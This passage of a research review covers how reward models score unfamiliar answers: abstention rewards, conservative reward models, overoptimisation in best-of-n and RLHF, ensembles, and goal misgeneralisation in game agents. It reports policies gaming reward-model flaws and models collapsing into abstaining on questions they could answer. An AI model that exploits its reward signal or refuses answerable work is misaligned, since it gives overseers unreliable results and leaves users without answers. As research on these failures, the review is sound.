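Both models accordingly favoured the correct answer on familiar questions, but as questions became less familiar, the first increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained. The results on TriviaQA were similar. If abstaining earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds 60%. The chance is well below that on TriviaQA questions that the pretrained model gets right at most five times in 12.

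The reward function was the same for every question, so nobody had to mark the unfamiliar ones for the second model. But reinforcement learning only reinforces answers that the model produces, so a model that never abstains at the start might never learn to abstain when that is the better option. The researchers had therefore first trained the MMLU models to choose E half of the time and the TriviaQA models to say "I don't know" 40% of the time.

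### Reward models that learn to trust or distrust

The third set of experiments used reward models trained to take a question and an answer and predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Half of the familiar training examples had correct answers and half had incorrect ones. The unfamiliar examples all had correct answers in one version and all had incorrect answers in the other.

As the test questions became less familiar, the first reward model's predictions approached 1 and the second's approached 0, for both correct and incorrect answers. If half of the training examples were familiar, the averages over the whole training set would have been 0.75 and 0.25. A reward model can therefore be trained on a balanced dataset and still give high scores to nearly all unfamiliar answers, if the unfamiliar examples in that dataset are good answers.

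This can easily happen, because developers often train a reward model on answers from a more knowledgeable source. Suppose that source writes about an obscure actor and 70% of its claims are true. A weaker reward model can't distinguish the true claims from the false ones, so it learns that such claims usually deserve a high score. When the policy later invents claims about other obscure actors, the reward model gives those high scores too.

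The researchers argue that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. If the reward model scores an invented fact as true, reinforcement learning trains the policy to invent more facts. If it scores a true but obscure fact as false, the policy learns to leave that fact out, which only makes the answer less informative.

### Building a conservative reward model

A conservative reward model, one that does not overestimate reward on unfamiliar inputs, needs unfamiliar training examples with low rewards. The researchers get these examples from a fine-tuned language model's mistakes. They fine-tune a pretrained model to do the task, have it answer a set of prompts, and label the answers with their true rewards. They then train the reward model on the labeled answers, starting from the same pretrained model.

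This works because the two models share their gaps in knowledge. When the reward model can't check a claim, the model that wrote it was probably guessing, so the claim is usually false and gets a low label. Suppose that only 20% of the writing model's claims about obscure actors are true. If each true fact earns +2 and each false one −3, a claim that is true with probability $p$ is worth $5p - 3$ on average. The reward model then falls back on predicting −2 for each claim it can't check, and the policy learns to drop such claims. If the more knowledgeable writer had supplied the claims, 70% would have been true, the fallback would have been +0.5, and the policy would have gained by adding claims the reward model couldn't check.

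In the experiment, policies based on Llama 2 7B wrote one-sentence biographies and summaries of film and book plots. The conservative reward model was trained on Llama 2 7B's own answers, while the standard one was trained on answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to the same prompts. Each used 10,000 examples per task, labelled by FActScore, an automated tool that splits a text into individual facts and checks them against reference sources. The standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward of new answers on unfamiliar subjects, but the conservative one did not.

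The researchers then trained one policy with each reward model, starting each from the same supervised model. The table gives the average share of facts that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Under these rewards, a fact is worth stating only if it is true more than 60% of the time. Only the policies trained with the conservative reward model reached that level on average. They stated about as many true facts as the policies trained with the standard reward model, and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a small yellow dog that lives with a boy named Jimmy, while the policy trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films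 featuring puppets.

The improvement may not come from conservatism alone, because the standard reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's text and the conservative one on Llama 2 7B's. The policies' answers resemble Llama 2 7B's text much more, so the standard reward model faced a covariate shift that the conservative one largely avoided. A reward model is usually more accurate on text like its training data, whatever it predicts by default on unfamiliar inputs. A cleaner test would keep the text the same and change only the rewards of the unfamiliar examples, as in the experiments on MMLU and TriviaQA, and then train a policy with each reward model. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic errors in it would favour policies that learned to exploit them.

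### What abstention costs in correct answers

Since 2025, several groups have trained newer models with a reward for abstaining that is higher than the reward for a wrong answer but lower than the reward for a right one. They start from the same reasoning as the two-reward experiment above and measure how many right answers the models lose.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Abstaining earned −1 in one version of the reward and 0 in the other. The table shows averages over CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The abstention rates are calculated by subtracting the percentages of right and wrong answers from 100%.

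| Model | Documents | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | no | −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | no | 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | yes | −1 | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
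| Qwen2.5 7B | yes | 0 | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 29 to 58 percentage points and right answers by 6 to 10 points. The models may not have known all the right answers they failed to give, since a model that has to answer everything also gets more practice at answering.

As the reward for abstaining rises, the model loses more right answers for each wrong answer it avoids. On CRAG with documents, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 lowered Llama's right answers by about 1 point and its wrong answers by 7.5 points. Raising it further to +0.5 lowered right answers by another 6 points and wrong answers by less than 4.

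Wei and colleagues also tested the supervised alternative. They asked the model each training question 256 times and, if it never answered correctly, changed the target answer to "I don't know", much like the relabelling of unfamiliar TriviaQA questions. They then tested the fine-tuned model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike anything in its fine-tuning data. It solved 2.4% of them and abstained on 91.3%, although the model had solved 83.0% before fine-tuning. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. Training the supervised model to be cautious about obscure facts had apparently also made it cautious about a new kind of question, including questions well within its ability.

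Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer instead. They had found that released models almost never abstain, whatever penalty the prompt states, so they trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. The model received a reward of +1 for a right answer and 0 for abstaining.

| Penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
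|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by 1 percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed another 3.5 percentage points of errors, but also about 25 percentage points of right answers. The larger penalty can still be worthwhile when errors are that harmful. If each error subtracts 10 from the score, the model trained with that penalty averages about 0.35 per problem, while the model trained without a penalty averages about -0.25.

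Models can often answer correctly after first abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1, then asked it again, up to 64 times, whenever it abstained. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports a milder trade-off in larger models, where moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without severely hurting performance.

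### When a model stops answering

On the logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on everything. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but this fell back to 10% by step 300. *KARL* (2026) calls this danger an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions, so abstaining is the best response in those groups, and the model can learn to abstain on every question.

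One might expect the penalty for leaving the reference policy to prevent this, since the reference policy answers most questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not. Let the model answer with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a score it computes for the question and $v_0$ is the reference policy's score. The slope of the KL penalty is

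$$\frac{d}{dv}\,\mathrm{KL} = \sigma'(v)\,(v - v_0)$$

The factor $\sigma'(v)$ equals the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining, so it approaches 0 as the model stops answering. The training signal from the rewards contains the same factor, so the incentive to answer easy questions and the pull towards the reference policy both almost vanish. If the reference policy answers 88% of the time, the pull towards it is about 0.5 when the model answers half of the questions, but only about 0.001 when the model answers one in 10,000.

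Che and colleagues identify three conditions for this collapse: abstaining is a separate action, answering every question loses points on average, and the questions share the parameters that determine whether the model answers. Because the parameters are shared, the many questions the model gets wrong also make it less likely to answer the ones it gets right. If each question had its own parameter, training would approach Chow's rule.

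The logic puzzles fit the second condition fairly well. If a model answered every puzzle with the accuracy reached without any penalty, it would average about +0.04 per puzzle at a penalty of 5, −0.8 at 10 and −2.4 at 20. The collapse was temporary at a penalty of 10 and lasting at 20.

To test the mechanism, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering on a separate set of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000.

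In a single run, the larger Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering just as fast, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so it still declined many questions it could have answered.

The result seems to conflict with *TruthRL*, where models kept answering. Che and colleagues point out that *TruthRL* used a penalty of only 1 and that answering every training question may still have earned a positive reward on average. The low penalty also avoids a problem with GRPO that concerned He and colleagues. Once a model rarely answers, a group of samples usually contains at most one answer, so only the sign of that answer's reward matters and every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to make the model answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but in these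 groups the threshold falls to 50%.

Che and colleagues propose to take abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$, and developers discard answers below a chosen confidence when they deploy it. The training reward is

$$\alpha\,Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is essential. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0%. With $\alpha = 2$, honest reporting earns 1.39 in the first case and 1 in the second, so accuracy pays.

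On the same mixture of questions, this method raised the share that the 1.5B model answered from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, Mohamadi and colleagues found that their penalty-trained models did better on MATH than a model trained to state its confidence, whenever errors were penalized. That model stated its confidence in words, whereas Che and colleagues used a small trained classifier to read confidence from the network's internal activations, and did not test confidence stated in words.

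## Measurements of preference-trained reward models under shift and optimisation

Most reward models behind chat systems learn from pairs of answers, so a model that reverted fully to an average prediction would give both answers in a pair the same score. Reversion would therefore shrink the gap between their scores. Researchers have seen the gap shrink on badly garbled text, but much less on moderately unfamiliar text. On answers from an optimised policy, scores from different reward models diverge more, and scores from the reward model the policy is optimised against keep rising.

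### Confidence on translated and scrambled text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, come close to measuring reversion. They tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one. The prompt is the text to summarise. The model's confidence on a pair is the probability it gives to the summary with the higher score:

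$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|R_1-R_2|}}$$

A gap of 1.9 between the scores means 87% confidence, a gap of 0.4 means 60%, and equal scores mean 50%.

LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. The calibration error in the table is the average difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of pairs with similar confidence. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most this error, which gives the last column.

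| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

If the model was overconfident at every level, the upper limits are the actual averages. In that case, translating only the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about 1 point, so the model hardly moved towards indifference.

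The researchers varied the shift more finely by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence. As they changed more, confidence dropped quickly to match the lower accuracy, until calibration was better than on ordinary text. Translating the summaries had a similar effect to changing about 15% of their words. Changing the prompt had much less effect, even when it contained only random words, so the model apparently judged the summaries mostly without using the text they summarised.

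Reversion predicts the late drop in confidence, but the drop comes when the summaries are strings of random words, where confidence matters little because neither summary is better. A policy in training usually writes fluent text that differs moderately from the reward model's training data, which is probably closer to the range where this model was overconfident.

Translated summaries also seem to have generally scored lower than English ones. To detect unfamiliar text, LeVine and colleagues combined the two scores of each pair into $-\log(e^{R_1}+e^{R_2})$, which is high when both scores are low. This measure separated pairs with translated summaries from English pairs with an AUROC of 73%. Such a downward drift would help when an unfamiliar answer competes with familiar answers to the same prompt. But the preference loss doesn't guarantee it, and the result comes from one small reward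 model and one kind of task.

The same data would allow a direct measurement of reversion. For a confidence of $p$, the KL divergence from indifference is

$$\log 2 + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is 0.31 at 87% and 0.02 at 60%. LeVine and colleagues did not report this distance.

### Agreement on held-out data, disagreement after optimisation

Reward models that perform equally well on familiar data can score a trained policy's answers quite differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same data, giving 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, the largest models picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8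 points between models.

The researchers used each reward model for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. They then scored the selected answer with the other reward models. The table shows average scores for the largest models on Reddit summaries.

| $n$ | Model that picked | Others with the same pretraining | Others with different pretraining |
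|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Using a reward model to choose among 64 summaries gains 2.21 points over a random choice when the same model scores the result, but 1.68 points when models with different pretraining score it. About a quarter of the apparent gain is therefore error specific to the model that made the choice, and the proportion is similar for $n = 2$ and $n = 8$. The full error may be larger, because this comparison can't detect mistakes that all the models share.

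When choosing one summary out of 64, two reward models with different pretraining agreed in 26% of cases, and two with the same pretraining agreed in 43%. The models' rankings of the policy's answers became less similar during reinforcement learning, particularly under a weak KL penalty.

These results count against a shared default, because reward models that all fell back on the same score for unfamiliar answers would differ little in their scores. Diverging rankings alone don't prove this, since tiny random differences between almost equal scores would also scramble the order. The size of the differences is better evidence. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on the average score of five reward models. The variance between the five rose almost threefold during training, whereas reversion to a common score would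 have made it fall. Training pushed the policy towards answers that at least one of the five overrated, so this result applies to answers selected in that way, not to unfamiliar answers in general. Neither group measured how far the scores were from a constant.

### Centring the scores

The preference loss depends only on differences between scores, so each reward model's scores can be offset by a different amount for each prompt, and scores from different models have no common zero.

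Suppose model A gives two answers scores of 5 and 4, and model B gives them −3 and −1. Taking the minimum score for each answer would always select B's, so A's scores would have no effect. Centring the scores by subtracting each model's average over the pair changes A's to +0.5 and −0.5 and B's to −1 and +1. The minimum is now −1 for the first answer, from B, and −0.5 for the second, from A. A median has the same problem without centring.

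Eisenstein and colleagues build the centring into training. In effect, the loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}) + \eta\,(r_{\text{better}} + r_{\text{worse}})^2$$

with $\eta = 0.01$. The second term pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Reward models trained on separate labels for individual answers, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need it, because their labels already fix the level.

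Centring also changes the optimal constant solution. A model that gives every answer the score $c$ now has a loss of $\log 2 + 4\eta c^2$, which is lowest at $c = 0$. This gives the model a definite score to revert to, although the pull towards it is weak. A score of 0 isn't especially cautious, because it lies halfway between better and worse answers in training. An unfamiliar answer that scored 0 would rank above a familiar answer of below-average quality.

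### Why search defeats an average

Even if scores on unfamiliar answers drift to a harmless average, searching for the highest score favours exceptions. Among $n$ independent errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest averages 1.54 for $n = 10$, 2.51 for $n = 100$ and 3.24 for $n = 1{,}000$.

Suppose a reward model gives a good familiar answer a score of 1, and its scores for unfamiliar answers, all of them bad, are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each unfamiliar answer has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 1. The chance that at least one does is 21% among ten answers and 90% among 100. So even when the average score for unfamiliar answers has reverted completely, a search over enough of them will probably find a bad answer that scores higher than the good one.

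Reversion would protect the agent only if the spread of the scores shrank as their average drifted. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 100 scores would average only 0.25. Measurements of average predictions over a test set, like most of those on image classifiers, don't establish that the spread shrinks.

A simple model also accounts for the steady proportion of error in best-of-$n$ sampling. Let the predicted reward be the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with variances $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. When a reward model picks the highest prediction, the error's share of the predicted gain is

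$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

for every $n$. If the error variance is a third of the true variance, the share is 25%, close to what Eisenstein and colleagues found for their largest models.

In this model, a larger $n$ always improves the true reward, but more slowly than predicted. The true reward can fall only if some answers have errors out of proportion to their quality. Suppose one answer in 100 is useless but has a feature that makes it score higher than any ordinary answer. Best-of-10 sampling returns a useless answer 10% of the time, best-of-100 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-512 does so 99% of the time. Choosing among the ordinary answers can improve the average result when $n$ is small, but when $n$ is large, most of the returned answers are useless.

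### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much. The gold model labelled the pairs used to train smaller reward models, and it scored the policy's answers while the policy optimised a smaller model's predictions. According to Coste and colleagues' summary of the study, overoptimisation persisted regardless of the smaller model's size, although larger models and more training data reduced it.

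Researchers usually plot such curves against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-$n$ sampling, they use

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 3.6 for $n = 100$ and 8.4 for $n = 12{,}500$. Coste and colleagues treat this as the actual divergence, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it is only an upper bound.

Later experiments used human preferences in place of a gold model's labels. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts under KL penalties of different strengths and scored the summaries with a larger reward model. The ensemble columns in the table use the average of five reward models with different pretraining.

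| KL penalty | Smallest, single | Smallest, ensemble | Largest, single | Largest, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 1.73 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models (220 million parameters), relaxing the penalty helps at first and then makes the summaries much worse. With the largest, quality keeps rising over the whole range. This result may be too favourable, because the larger model that scored the summaries had trained on the same preferences and could share their mistakes. When a separate language model, PaLM 2, evaluated the policies trained with the largest reward models, further optimisation did harm in more cases.

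Answers to mathematics problems can be checked against an answer key, so no second model is needed to judge them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used Llama 3.2 3B to generate up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem they took from GSM8K, then used a reward model to select one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers per problem.

### What a low training error can't guarantee

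Lukas Fluri and colleagues, in a summary of their 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, ask when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They measure failure by regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. Given a permitted error $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, they call a training distribution safe if maximising predicted reward gives a policy with regret below $L$ for every reward model whose average error on that distribution is at most $\epsilon$. The error is a fraction of the range of true rewards.

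There is a positive result. If the training distribution gives some probability to every action in every situation, it is safe for a small enough error. It suffices that

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\text{range}\,J_R}{\text{range}\,R}\cdot\min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, $\text{range}\,J_R$ is the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies, and $\min D(s,a)$ is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action. This last term makes the permitted error very small. With a million equally likely combinations and a regret limit of 0.1, the permitted error is at most 0.00000007. A prompt has far more than a million possible answers, which makes the permitted error even smaller. The bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so a better proof would not help much.

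For a fixed error, many training distributions are unsafe, meaning that a reward model can stay within that error and still favour a bad policy. Suppose some policy has regret of at least $L$, and the actions it takes make up less than $\epsilon$ of the training data. A reward model can give those actions the highest score and match the true reward everywhere else. Its average error stays below $\epsilon$, but the bad policy maximises its predictions. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous questions but replaces every space with a cat emoji. Such answers are so rare in training that a reward model could rate them highly with almost no loss of accuracy.

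Collecting different data may not solve the problem. If the permitted error is $\epsilon$ and there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies whose actions don't overlap, every training distribution is unsafe. For example, with a permitted error of 1% and 100 harmful styles of answer, at least one style must make up no more than 1% of the data.

A KL penalty doesn't restore the guarantee either. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, the theorem requires that every prompt has a bad answer to which the reference policy gives a sufficiently low, but positive, probability. The training pairs also come from the reference policy, so a very rare answer hardly affects the reward model's loss, whatever its score. But a high enough score can make that answer likely after optimisation. If the reference policy gives an answer a probability of one in a billion, $\beta$ is 0.5 and all other answers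 have equal scores, a score 10.4 points above theirs makes that answer as likely as all the others together under the optimal policy. When the error is small enough, the positive theorem for regularised training guarantees only that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy.

These theorems show that a harmful reward model can exist within the permitted error, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and they describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. Reversion could be one reason that typical results are better, because a network that gave the emoji answers an average score would not be the harmful model in the proof. However, a policy can exploit a single overrated style, so reversion on most rare answers would not be enough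 to prevent harm.

### Scoring by the minimum or by disagreement

Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and used their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. An ensemble of this kind can score an answer by the mean, by the minimum, or by the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j R_j\Big)^2$$

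Suppose four of five models score one answer at 2 and the fifth scores it at −3, while all five score a second answer at 0.8.

| Rule | Disputed answer | Undisputed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | −3.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −1.0 | 0.8 |

The mean selects the disputed answer, and both pessimistic rules reject it. Taking the minimum works as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the reward.

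The experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model to supply the preferences. The main results are for 44-million-parameter reward models. The five members of each ensemble had the same pretraining and data but were fine-tuned with different random seeds. To imitate disagreement between human raters, the researchers also repeated every experiment with 25% of the labels flipped.

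In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimisation. Their final gold scores were about 30% higher than those of single reward models when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Using the plain mean worked nearly as well with clean labels but still led to overoptimisation with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the pessimistic rules reduced it but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final score. On noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but only about 20% when the objective penalised variance. Ensembles of four or five models were enough, and most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked.

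*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from a single formula. Imagine an opponent who may replace the believed distribution of an answer's reward with a worse one, but who pays a price of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest value the opponent can reach is

$$-\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The formula gives the mean when $\beta$ is very large, because the opponent can change nothing, and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches 0, because the opponent can then do anything. For a normal distribution, it subtracts $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ from the mean, which is the usual variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The paper uses the same $\beta$ in the policy's KL penalty but notes that the two values could differ.

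The bell-curve version can be badly wrong when one member scores an answer very differently from the others. The next table applies both versions to the disputed answer. The variance is 5 rather than 4 because the paper corrects for the small sample by dividing by four instead of five.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −4.00 |
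| 0.05 | −2.92 | −49.00 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the bell-curve score is already below −3, the lowest score any member gave. The paper still recommends this version for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score and five members are too few to estimate the shape of the distribution well. Even the variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. The recommendation is based on theory, since the paper does not compare the two versions experimentally.

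### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement among ensemble members reveals an error only if at least one of them doesn't make it. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how far this condition holds by comparing ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries, the larger evaluator preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model. Using an ensemble's mean score raised this to 87.3% when the members shared their pretraining and to 90.0% when they did not. Using the minimum score in the latter ensemble, the most pessimistic rule, gave 88.3%.

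The policies still exploited flaws that all members of the ensemble shared. A policy trained for helpfulness came to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Policies trained on Reddit preferences wrote summaries about twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the original. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote short summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Every member scored these habits highly, so neither averaging the scores nor measuring disagreement between them could prevent the habits.

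This conclusion is more pessimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, who write that their method practically eliminates overoptimisation. The two groups used different tests. Human preferences may contain subtler patterns for a policy to exploit than the labels of a gold reward model do. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues measured policies still in training, which may not yet have learned how best to exploit the reward model.

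Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to how networks extrapolate. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may be wrong in the same way.

A variance penalty would also miss strange answers if all the ensemble members reverted to the same score. If all five gave a strange answer a score of 0, their variance would be 0 and so would the penalty. The ensemble would then rank that answer above a familiar one that every member scored at −0.5. A variance penalty works best when the members extrapolate differently, so its protection does not simply add to any protection that reversion provides.

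### Penalties for unusual answers

Other remedies leave the reward model unchanged and penalise unfamiliarity directly. The conservative reward models for biographies and plots instead learn low rewards from suitable training examples.

One approach keeps the selected answers close to what the policy usually writes. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that their version, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. Best-of-$n$ sampling has no such guarantee. Yu and colleagues object that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative in practice. It limits the whole distribution of selected answers, so it treats all unusual answers alike, including those better than the usual ones.

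Their alternative, which they call caution, estimates uncertainty for each answer separately. A small network $P$ learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features $T$ on the policy's typical answers. It should succeed on similar answers and fail on strange ones, so the selection rule subtracts its error from the predicted reward $\hat r$:

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$$

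In a simplified linear setting, Yu and colleagues proved that this rule beats best-of-$n$ sampling by a margin that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$. They tested it on GSM8K, on harder mathematics problems from MATH-500 and on the reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. They had trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table shows peak accuracy and then accuracy with 512 answers per problem.

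| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with caution | Caution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution clearly reduces the damage from extra samples. But on the two unfamiliar tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer works better than the combination in the table. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model alone ends at 1.7%, though random guessing should do far better because many of the tasks are multiple-choice. The model was probably selecting texts with no readable answer, and avoiding such texts accounts for much of the improvement from caution there.

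The objection to Huang and colleagues' method therefore applies to caution too, though less strongly. The penalty measures how unusual an answer is to the small network, not whether the reward model is wrong about it. Suppose a routine answer has a predicted reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.2, while a better, more unusual answer has a correctly predicted reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.5. Caution selects the routine answer, because its reward after the penalty is 0.8 and the better answer's is 0.5. This does little harm on school mathematics, where a typical solution is usually correct. A harder test would use problems on which most of the policy's answers are wrong in the same familiar way and the correct solution is rare.

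## Guarantees and trials for agents that act over many steps

A language model can end an exchange by declining to answer, but an agent that drives a car or plays a game often has no way to abstain. It chooses hundreds of actions in a row, each of which changes the situation it faces next. In trials, agents without special training have shown little sign of becoming careful in unfamiliar situations.

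### Competent agents with the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

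The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal. Falling into the lava would instead be a failure of capability. To separate the two formally, they compare how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents and under a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, this measure gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-seeking to an agent that reliably walked to the goal's old position, and 7% to one that had memorised a single route and got lost.

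They found the same pattern in three other games.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

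In the last game only opened chests earn a reward, and half of the keys in the test were useless.

The success rate in CoinRun overstates how well the agents pursue the coin, because the coin often lies in their path anyway. In a later trial, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the ordinary trained agent did so only 3.63 percentage points more often. The paper suggests that this advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

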